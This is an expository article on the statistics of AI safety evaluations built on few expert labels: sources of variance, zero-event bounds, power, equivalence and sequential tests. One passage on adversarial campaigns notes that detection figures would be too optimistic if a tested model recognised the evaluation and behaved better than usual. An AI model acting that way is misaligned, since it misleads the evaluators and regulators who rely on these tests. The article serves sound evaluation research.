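# Statistical power and seed variance in safety evaluations with few expert labels

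## Safety evaluations with few expert labels, and why their results vary

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model produces harmful output. Evaluators collect the model's responses to a set of prompts, the questions or instructions a user might type. Someone then labels each response as harmful or acceptable under a stated scoring rule, and the share labelled harmful is the harm rate. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence.

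Responses to some prompts are easy to label. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 requests that a model ought to refuse, ten in each of 44 categories that range from insults to terrorism. A response counts as harmful if it gives substantial help with the request, and a small language model trained on human-labelled examples judges whether it does. Responses to other prompts need a specialist, such as a clinician to decide whether a suggested dose could injure a patient or whether a reply to a suicidal user made matters worse, or a biologist to decide whether a laboratory protocol would work. An expert label is a judgement of this sort by a qualified person.

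### Why expert labels are scarce

Expert labels are slow and expensive to produce. The plan for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the medical benchmark HealthBench, allowed an hour of physicians' time per case: 30 minutes to write it and 15 for each of two reviewers. Eighty cases came to about 80 physician-hours and 860,000 yen. The language model that graded answers in the same project made about 7,300 judgements an hour. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 usable rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer to a given case should contain. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric, compared with two cents for one written by a language model. Legal labels can cost far more. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite CUAD, a set of 510 labelled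 contracts estimated to have cost $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract. They note that specialised benchmarks with high-quality labels often hold only tens to hundreds of examples per task.

Few people know enough about some hazards to judge them. To decide whether its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic relied mostly on evaluations by human experts. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, those evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace that expertise, but they wanted the conclusion to rest on evaluations by more experts.

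Even a developer with a large pool of clinicians gets only hundreds of labels per question. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and the comparisons use 677 for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 630 for self-harm and suicide, and 507 for emotional reliance on the model. The medical safety benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) has 100 core cases across ten specialties. Model responses, by contrast, cost almost nothing to generate. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) collected 42,230 responses from five models in counselling conversations and 5,324 judgements from trained clinical reviewers.

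The number of labels also overstates how much data a study has on harmful responses, because most responses are harmless. This matters most when researchers test whether an LLM judge, a language model that labels outputs in place of a person, reliably catches harm. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), three physicians rated 72 responses from a set enriched for unsafe answers. Sixty-six could be judged, and the estimate of how often the LLM judge catches an unsafe response is based on 6 to 8 cases. On another set in the same project, the researchers discarded one physician's labels. That physician had called 87.8% of responses unsafe, compared with 5.8% on a companion set, and had pasted nearly the same rationale into 79 of 90 items.

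### Four sources of variation

If a second team repeated an evaluation with equal care, its harm rate would almost certainly differ from the first team's. The difference could come from the prompts, the responses, the labels or the training run.

Prompts vary in difficulty, so the score depends on which ones the evaluators happened to write. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats an evaluation's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, so the score is an estimate of the score on that population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model answered a given question the same way every time, the random choice of questions would shift a score like that by about five questions, so a gap of two is weak evidence that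 the second model is better. Related prompts add to the uncertainty. The NOHARM researchers made 1,000 variants of their 100 cases, but a model that misreads a case will tend to misread its variants too, so the variants carry less information than 1,000 unrelated cases would. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect.

A language model also picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. The resulting variation in the score is called response noise. Fraser and colleagues ran their benchmark five times on one unchanged model, and the scores varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change how a researcher interprets the result. Evaluators can reduce this noise by averaging over several responses to each prompt. They can also lower the temperature, the setting that controls how random the word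 choice is, but Miller advises against this unless the low-temperature model is the one under study, because it changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average score.

Results can also depend on who labels the responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses with a shared, calibrated rubric. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers commonly want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. Some raters scored consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each psychiatrist defended a coherent clinical philosophy. One put safety first, for instance, while another cared more about keeping the user engaged. OpenAI reports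 that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time, but they faced a coarser choice between desirable and undesirable, and two people who label at random will also agree fairly often. The two sets of figures are hard to compare directly, but at either level of agreement, a different panel could well produce a different harm rate.

Results still vary when language models replace the experts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three LLM judges label 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%.

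The last source of variation is randomness in fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task or change its behaviour. Many safety studies compare fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data contain nothing harmful. A number called the seed fixes the random choices made during fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of some newly added weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce two different models, and their harm rates can differ. Few studies can detect this difference. Fraser and colleagues point out that researchers usually run a fine-tuning experiment only once, because computing time is expensive.

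Evaluators' deliberate choices also shift the harm rate. A stricter scoring rule, for example, raises the rate even when the model is unchanged. OpenAI selected test conversations that were likely to draw a bad response, so its error rates describe hard cases and would greatly overstate the rate in ordinary use. Kaur therefore argues that a harm rate belongs jointly to the model, the method of eliciting responses, the scoring rule, the threat the evaluators had in mind and the way they sampled.

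### What an error bar covers

The standard error of a harm rate measures how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the same study many times. Researchers use it, or a related formula, to compute a confidence interval, which is a range that would contain the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%, over many repetitions. The rate at which such intervals contain the true value in practice is called their coverage, and it can be lower than the stated rate.

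*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) reports a clinician review of answers that models gave after reading false medical information. The clinicians placed 34 of 89 answers (38.2%) in the worst class, meaning wrong, shaped by the false information and potentially seriously harmful. The 95% confidence interval runs from 28.8% to 48.6%, which is typical for an evaluation with so few expert labels. This interval covers only the chance variation in which tasks and responses were reviewed. It does not account for how a stricter panel of clinicians or a new training run of the same models could change the figure.

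An error bar includes variation only from the things a study changes. If a team collects one response to each of many prompts, the usual standard error includes variation from both prompts and responses. If the team instead reruns the same prompts ten times and reports the spread of the scores, it measures only the variation in responses. Wang criticises this practice because the spread can be close to zero even when a different set of prompts would give a quite different score.

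Adding prompts does not reduce error from a source that stays fixed. If one judge labels everything, doubling the number of prompts narrows the interval but does not change that judge's bias. Messing found that in applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that also allowed for the choice of judge and instructions. In simulations, the coverage of the usual intervals got worse as the number of items grew. The same problem arises with the training seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used a benchmark of 1,000 items with a conventional error bar of ±3.4 percentage points, and training variance was roughly twice as large. That project measured accuracy in a language with little training data, so the ratio may be quite different for harm rates, but a conventional error bar omits training variance in either case.

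When a study compares models, its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. A study with 30% power misses a real difference of that size 70% of the time, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the models are equally safe. Researchers often calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference the study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. It depends on the number of labels and on how common harm is. Miller recommends calculating it before running an evaluation. Kaur draws a parallel with early drug approvals, in which small trials without observed side effects counted as evidence of safety until disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to require trials with adequate power.

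Researchers use expert labels to estimate harm rates and also to check the calibration of automatic classifiers and LLM judges. These often attach a confidence to each label, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the labels are correct. If a classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the labels it gives 80% confidence are correct. A classifier that is right 95% of the time but reports 80% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated. Checking calibration requires labels from someone more reliable than the classifier, so a shortage of experts limits this measurement too. The most common summary of calibration, expected calibration error, also depends on how the researcher groups the predictions.

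### Two models and 100 prompts

For example, a developer might fine-tune a model with two recipes, training once with each, to produce models A and B. Both models answer the same 100 prompts once. Experts label 8 of model A's responses and 4 of model B's as harmful. A safety classifier, a model that sorts responses into harmful and safe, also labels these responses, giving its labels confidence scores of about 80%.

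The set is the same size as NOHARM's core, and its results could easily be read as showing that recipe B halves the harm rate. Published reports do make similar claims. OpenAI's clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from a new model than from an older one, but they had five to seven times as many responses per topic as this set has.

Whether the headline holds depends partly on facts that the two totals leave out, such as how many of B's four harmful answers came on prompts that A also failed. With another hundred prompts or another panel of experts, the gap might have narrowed or reversed. A developer who only wants to choose which of these two finished models to release can ignore the models that other seeds would have produced. But the claim that recipe B makes models safer is also about those other models, and the developer has only one model from each recipe.

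The developer may also be tempted to have the classifier label thousands more responses, since this would cost almost nothing. That would help only if its labels are good enough, and the only evidence of that is the classifier's stated confidence and the same small set of expert labels. What can the developer conclude from 8 against 4, and how far can anyone trust the 80%?

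## Theory: what a number of labels can show about harm rates

To judge a gap between 8 and 4 harmful responses, a reader needs to know how precisely 100 labels measure one model's harm rate. Suppose at first that the experts label every response correctly and that the prompts are independent, so a harmful response to one prompt does not make a harmful response to another more likely.

### When no response is harmful

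The simplest result to analyse is a clean sheet, in which experts label none of n responses as harmful. Let p be the model's true harm rate. Each response is acceptable with probability 1 − p, so all n are acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a harm rate of 10% would almost never get through 100 prompts cleanly, but a model with a rate of 1% would do so 37% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean sheet would have exactly a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

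p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 prompts the bound is 2.95%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table gives the exact bound and this approximation, along with the chance that a model with a true rate of 1% or 0.1% would produce no harmful responses. The last row uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests.

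| Prompts, none harmful | 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of a clean sheet at a true rate of 1% | Chance at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 0.5% | 59% |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule of three in the medical literature back to 1975 and explains that drug regulators require it for side effects that no trial participant experienced. The standard account is a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a general form for other error rates. For an error rate of α and n prompts with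 no harmful responses, it works out to an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/n) on the harm rate. At an error rate of 1%, finding no harmful responses to 100 prompts gives a bound of 4.5%.

The bound is a poor point estimate of the harm rate because it is close to the highest rate that the data allow. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate may lead to worse decisions later. Suppose an old model has a well-measured harm rate of 1%, and a new model gives no harmful responses to 100 prompts. If the developer uses the bound of 2.95% as the new model's harm rate, the old model looks safer, though the new model's true rate may well be lower. The paper instead recommends Bayesian analysis, in which the researcher starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible harm rates based on everything known beforehand, and updates it with the data. The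 prior matters a lot when there are no harmful responses. After 100 prompts without one, two common priors that statisticians regard as neutral, the uniform and the Jeffreys prior, give average harm rates of 0.98% and 0.50%.

### When a few responses are harmful

The usual textbook interval for a proportion is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) and p̂ is the observed rate. It works badly for rare harms. With no harmful responses its width is zero, as if 100 prompts had proved the model perfectly safe. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error at each candidate rate p instead of at the observed rate. It contains every p that satisfies:

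|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For model A, with 8 harmful responses out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 4.1% to 15.0%. For model B, with 4, it runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, describes the Wilson interval as more practical for small samples than the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the stated coverage. The choice matters little here, since the Clopper–Pearson intervals are 3.5–15.2% for A and 1.1–9.9% for B. With either method, 100 labels per model give an interval whose upper end is about four or more times its lower end.

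### The risk of a false certification

A developer might decide to release a model only if it gives no harmful replies in the evaluation. Kaur calls it a false certification when a model with an unacceptable harm rate passes such a test by luck. The probability of this is again (1 − p)^n, so the developer can work out beforehand how many prompts would keep it under 5%. That takes 299 independent prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give about a thousand harmful replies over a million conversations, yet it would pass StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

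Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the problem as a one-sided hypothesis test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026). Evaluators choose a threshold p₀ and assume that the model's harm rate is at least p₀. They reject this assumption only if they see so few harmful responses that the result would be unlikely at a rate of p₀. With no harmful responses, the test is the same as the calculation for false certification, but it can also allow for a few. To conclude at the 5% significance level that the rate is below 1%, evaluators need 299 prompts with no harmful response, 473 with one, or 628 with two.

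A test that allows no failures will also reject some safe models. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would give at least one harmful response to 299 prompts about 26% of the time. If the evaluators plan for 473 prompts and allow one failure, the same model passes 92% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that models lacked a capability had too little power at the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

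### How much a clean sheet should change someone's mind

Kaur also asks how strongly a clean sheet should shift a reader's belief between two specific harm rates. One is an elevated rate, p_u, and the other an acceptable rate, p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. For a clean sheet on n prompts it equals:

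[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The reader multiplies the prior odds of the elevated rate by this ratio. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, so even prior odds become about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and even odds become only 1.3 to 1. As harm gets rarer, finding no harm becomes almost equally likely under both rates, so that result does little to show which rate is correct.

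The required strength of evidence depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's example is a regulator who begins with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The odds of the elevated rate must then fall to 1:100. That takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds. For harms that rare, Kaur wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

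Kaur also concludes that for common harms, observing no failures is stronger evidence than observing one. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the result with no failures is 1.4 times as strong, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. But both results favour the lower rate here, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful responses to 520 prompts. As Kaur notes, one failure counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. Below about 0.13%, it is stronger evidence than no failures. So with 520 prompts, one failure both counts against the model and is weaker evidence than no failures only when the elevated rate is between those two values.

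The likelihood ratio also depends on which two harm rates the evaluators compare. Finding no harmful responses to 100 prompts favours a rate of 4% over 8% by about 70 to 1, but a model with a 4% rate would produce that result less than 2% of the time, so it is more natural to conclude that the true rate is lower than both. The same result favours 0.5% over 1% by only 1.7 to 1.

Kaur says that the mathematics is elementary and that the zero-event bound comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper. Kaur's contribution is to apply it to planning safety evaluations. The results assume a fixed scoring rule and approximately independent trials. The independence assumption fails when an expert tries a hundred attacks and adapts each one to the last response, so Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial.

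Skilled attackers may still provide better evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. To match that when comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses. But evaluators can only know the 90% figure by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate. The figure would also be too optimistic if the model under test recognised the evaluation and behaved better than usual. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) similarly argue in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that capability tests give only a lower bound on how dangerous a system is, and that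 this bound is further below the true level when the tests are insensitive.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A comparison between two models has its own standard error, from which Miller derives the number of prompts needed. Each response scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Each prompt gives a difference between model A's average score over K_A responses and model B's average score over K_B responses. The mean of these differences over all n prompts estimates the gap between the two harm rates.

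The difference on a single prompt varies partly because the models find different prompts hard. Let x_A be model A's long-run harm rate on one prompt, the share of harmful responses it would give after very many attempts, and let x_B be the same for model B. Miller writes the variance of x_A − x_B across prompts as:

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

The covariance is positive when both models tend to fail on the same prompts. Subtracting the models' scores then removes the variation in prompt difficulty that they share, so testing both models on the same prompts gives a more precise comparison than testing each on a separate set.

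Response noise adds to this variance. If σ_A² is the average variance of model A's score when it answers the same prompt again, averaging K_A responses reduces that part to σ_A²/K_A, and likewise for model B. Dividing the total by n gives the squared standard error of the mean difference:

SE² = (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the models are in fact equal, this happens by chance 5% of the time. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would find it significant. To raise that share to 80%, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect, δ, is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) × SE. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives Miller's formula:

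n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

In Miller's example, researchers want to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, there is no response noise, and ω² is 1/9. They need 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. The example has a small error in ω², which should be 1/12 because Miller assumes that each model's question scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the correlation between the models is 0.5. With the corrected value, the researchers need about 727 questions. A correlation of one third would make ω² equal to 1/9.

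In a second example, with 198 questions and a response noise of 1/6 for each model, Miller calculates that collecting ten responses per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. With the corrected ω², it falls from 12.9 to 6.8. Collecting more responses does not reduce the variation between questions.

Miller's advice to resample suits evaluations graded by computer better than those in which an expert has to read every response. Ten responses from each of two models to 198 questions require 3,960 labels. With the same number of labels, experts could grade one response from each model to 1,980 different questions, which would lower the minimum detectable effect from 6.8 points to about 4.1. So a team short of expert time should normally write more prompts before collecting more responses to the old ones, unless good prompts are also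 hard to write.

### Eight against four

In the running example, suppose the true harm rates are 8% and 4%. With one response per prompt, a score of 0 or 1 has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.0736 for model A and 0.0384 for model B. If the models answer separate sets of prompts, these variances add up to 0.112. To detect the 4-point difference with 80% power, the developer needs 2.8² × 0.112 / 0.04², or about 550 prompts per model, for a total of 1,100 expert labels. At 15 minutes per label, the time planned for a physician to review a case in JHealthBench-L, one reviewer would need 275 hours.

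With 100 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 percentage points, and the power to detect a real halving of the harm rate is about 22%. The observed gap of 4 points has a 95% interval from −2.6 to 10.6 points, so recipe B might be much safer than recipe A or slightly less safe.

Because both models answered the same prompts, the developer can compare them prompt by prompt, which can be somewhat more sensitive. In the most favourable case, model A also failed on all four prompts where model B failed, so the models differ on only four prompts and B did better on each. If the two models were equally safe, all four would still favour the same model one time in eight. A significant result on this test requires at least six prompts where the models differ, even if all of them favour the same model. If the failures don't overlap at all, the models differ on 12 prompts, eight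 of which favour B, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 39% of the time. A future study would need between about 190 and 580 prompts, depending on how much the models' failures overlap.

Rarer harms require much larger studies. At low rates, detecting a halving with 80% power takes roughly 47/p prompts per model, where p is the higher rate. With that many prompts, the worse model would be expected to produce about 47 harmful responses, however rare the harm is. Kaur finds that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test, like the one behind the 550 above, needs 4,670. AdvBench's 520 prompts give only 22.6% power for the same comparison. Yet if certifying a model requires no harmful responses to 299 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing.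 An evaluation can therefore be large enough to put a useful limit on one model's harm rate but far too small to compare two models.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 100 prompts per model and a standard error of 3.3 points, an observed gap must be about 6.6 points or more to be significant. If the true gap is 4 points, every significant result in the right direction must overstate it by at least 60%, and these results average about 8.5 points, more than twice the true gap. If laboratories publish mainly their significant improvements, readers will see exaggerated improvements even though every team has calculated correctly.

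*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports a large effect that nearly vanished in a bigger sample. The researchers measured how quickly extreme scores become rarer in a language model's outputs, and whether disturbing the model changed this. With 2,000 prompts per condition, the measure rose by 0.28, well above the 0.10 they had set as the minimum meaningful effect. Because the analysis used only the most extreme 5% of scores, it had 100 observations, but by the researchers' own calculation it needed 1,570. With up to 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

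### When prompts are related

Prompts that are versions of one scenario, or that come from one template, create a design effect. To calculate it, suppose n prompts come in families of m. Let σ² be the variance of a single score and ρ the correlation between two scores in the same family. The sum of one family's scores has m variance terms, each equal to σ², and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ². Its variance is therefore:

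mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

There are n/m independent families. Adding up their variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent prompts the variance would be σ²/n, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 100 prompts are as informative as about 53 independent ones. With families of 25 and the same correlation, it is 3.4. For NOHARM's 1,000 variants of 100 cases, a correlation of 0.5 would make the variants equivalent to 182 independent prompts. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of variants of the same cases would be equivalent to no more than 200.

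Evaluators don't need to know ρ in advance if they have scores from many families. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of the relationships directly:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i and s_j are the scores on two different prompts from the same family, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers every such ordered pair. When scores in a family tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. For a comparison between models, the same formula applies to the differences in score. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

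This method fails when every score is zero, because every product in the formula is then zero as well and the data contain no information about how related the prompts are. For this case, Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own harm rate, drawn from a distribution. The evaluators then have to assume a correlation or take it from earlier data. Under this model, with 300 prompts in 30 families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the risk of false certification at a 1% harm rate is 12%, compared with 5% for independent prompts. Keeping the risk under 5% takes about 430 prompts. Multiplying 299 by the design effect gives 568, which is more than needed here, because the design effect describes variance, not the probability that every score is zero.

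Repeated responses to one prompt also form a family. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.33–3.09%. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive one response at a time, and the harm rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures.

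### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally safe"

The difference between recipes A and B is not significant, but the test had only 22% power, so this is weak evidence that they are equally safe. To show that two models are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and start by assuming that the true difference is at least that large. They then run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. If both tests reject, they conclude that the difference lies within the margin. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

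In the running example, the 90% interval for A's harm rate minus B's runs from −1.5 to 9.5 points. The study could establish equivalence only with a margin wider than 9.5 points, which would be absurd for harm rates of 4% and 8%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoided choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one its data would support. In the running example, that would be about 9.5 points. Unlike a small safety evaluation, the paper had so many paired trials (more than 11,000) that even an effect too small to matter would have been statistically significant.

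Developers often need to show only that a new model is not appreciably more harmful than the old one, for example when the new model is cheaper or more helpful. This is one half of an equivalence claim. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls it non-inferiority and requires the 95% interval to stay on the acceptable side of the margin. In the running example, the interval for B's harm rate minus A's runs from −10.6 to 2.6 points, so a developer who had set a margin of 3 points beforehand could conclude that B's harm rate is no more than 3 points higher than A's. With a margin of 2 points, the result would be inconclusive.

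Showing that two models are equivalent usually takes more data than people expect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) studies claims that a compressed model, one stored with less precise numbers to save memory, performs as well as the original. In one experiment, two compression methods scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of answers were correct only under the first method and 8.5% only under the second. The scores were close because these differences nearly cancelled. Two models with equal harm rates might likewise fail on quite different prompts.

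Singh's formula for the number of items depends on the share of items on which the two models disagree, p_d, and on the margin m:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_d / m²

With 17.66% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, this gives 2,730 items. Singh describes this as enough for 80% power when the models are truly equal, but the actual power is about 60%, because an equivalence test can fail at either end of the margin and the formula allows a 20% chance of failure at each. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the requirement to about 3,780. By the same calculation, it takes about 1,640 prompts per model to show that two models are within 2 points of each other, if their failures are independent and both have true harm rates of 4%. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

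*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence tests for studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, with policy-relevant margins that researchers set in advance. It argues that in this field, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Few developers declare such margins, at least for compressed models. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited stated a numerical margin in advance.

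### Stopping early

All the sample sizes so far assume that the team fixes the number of prompts before it starts. When labels are expensive, teams are strongly tempted to check the results as they come in and stop once they seem clear, which raises the false positive rate of an ordinary test. A team that tests after each fifth of its data and stops at the first significant result will find a difference between two equally safe models about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that with continuous checking and no limit on the data, a false positive is eventually certain.

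Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, updates a likelihood ratio after every observation and stops when the ratio is high or low enough. *AgentAssay* uses it to check whether a new version of an AI agent has become worse, because each trial can cost up to a dollar. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt it to test for dangerous capabilities and report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

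Suppose evaluators want to show that a harm rate is below 1%, and they expect it to be about 0.1%. They start with a score of 1. Each acceptable response multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because such a response is slightly more likely at the lower rate. Each harmful response multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. If the score reaches 20, they stop and declare the rate to be below 1%. With no harmful responses, this takes 332 prompts, 33 more than a fixed test that allows no failures. Unlike in that test, the evaluators can continue after a harmful response, but they need about 254 more acceptable responses to make up for it. If the true rate is 0.1%, the score would reach 20 at prompt 332 about 72% of the time, whereas a fixed test that allows one failure always uses 473 prompts.

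The target of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it with a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. In a fair game, the gambler's chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often they check their winnings and whenever they choose to leave. A running score with this property is an e-process. The same theory provides confidence sequences, series of intervals that are valid at every sample size at once. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results to choose the questions that will narrow such an interval fastest. They estimate a model's capability on one fixed set of questions, so their intervals do not cover the uncertainty from having written those questions and not others.

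Zhou and colleagues let the auditor choose each new case based on earlier results. Practitioners often work this way with only 10 to 50 cases. Because the auditor looks for failures, the results can't be used to estimate an average harm rate. They can be used to test whether the model has a failure mode, which Zhou and colleagues define as a sufficiently large group of inputs on which its performance falls below a chosen threshold. They tried the method on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. Its output matched the human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories of facts. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate simulated test, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it with as few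 as 15–25 cases.

A pass in such an audit is much weaker evidence than a failure. In the simulations, auditors with weaker search strategies often passed models that did have a failure mode. The error guarantee still held, because a pass establishes only that this auditor would not find the problem. To claim that a model is robust in general, one also needs an auditor who would eventually find any failure mode that exists.

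### Testing many capabilities at once

Before releasing a model, a developer may test it for ten dangerous capabilities and report each one separately as absent. If each test has a 5% error rate and all ten capabilities are exactly at the threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one report is wrong, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the ten is allowed a 0.5% error rate. With a threshold of 1%, this raises the number of prompts that must all produce no harmful response from 299 to 528 per capability. The correction works even if the tests are not independent, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

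Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also consider the Simes correction, which is less strict. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the capability were at the threshold. The correction ranks the p-values and, with ten tests, compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. It requires assumptions about how the tests depend on one another. On its own, it supports only the conclusion that at least one of the capabilities is absent, and identifying which one takes a further step.

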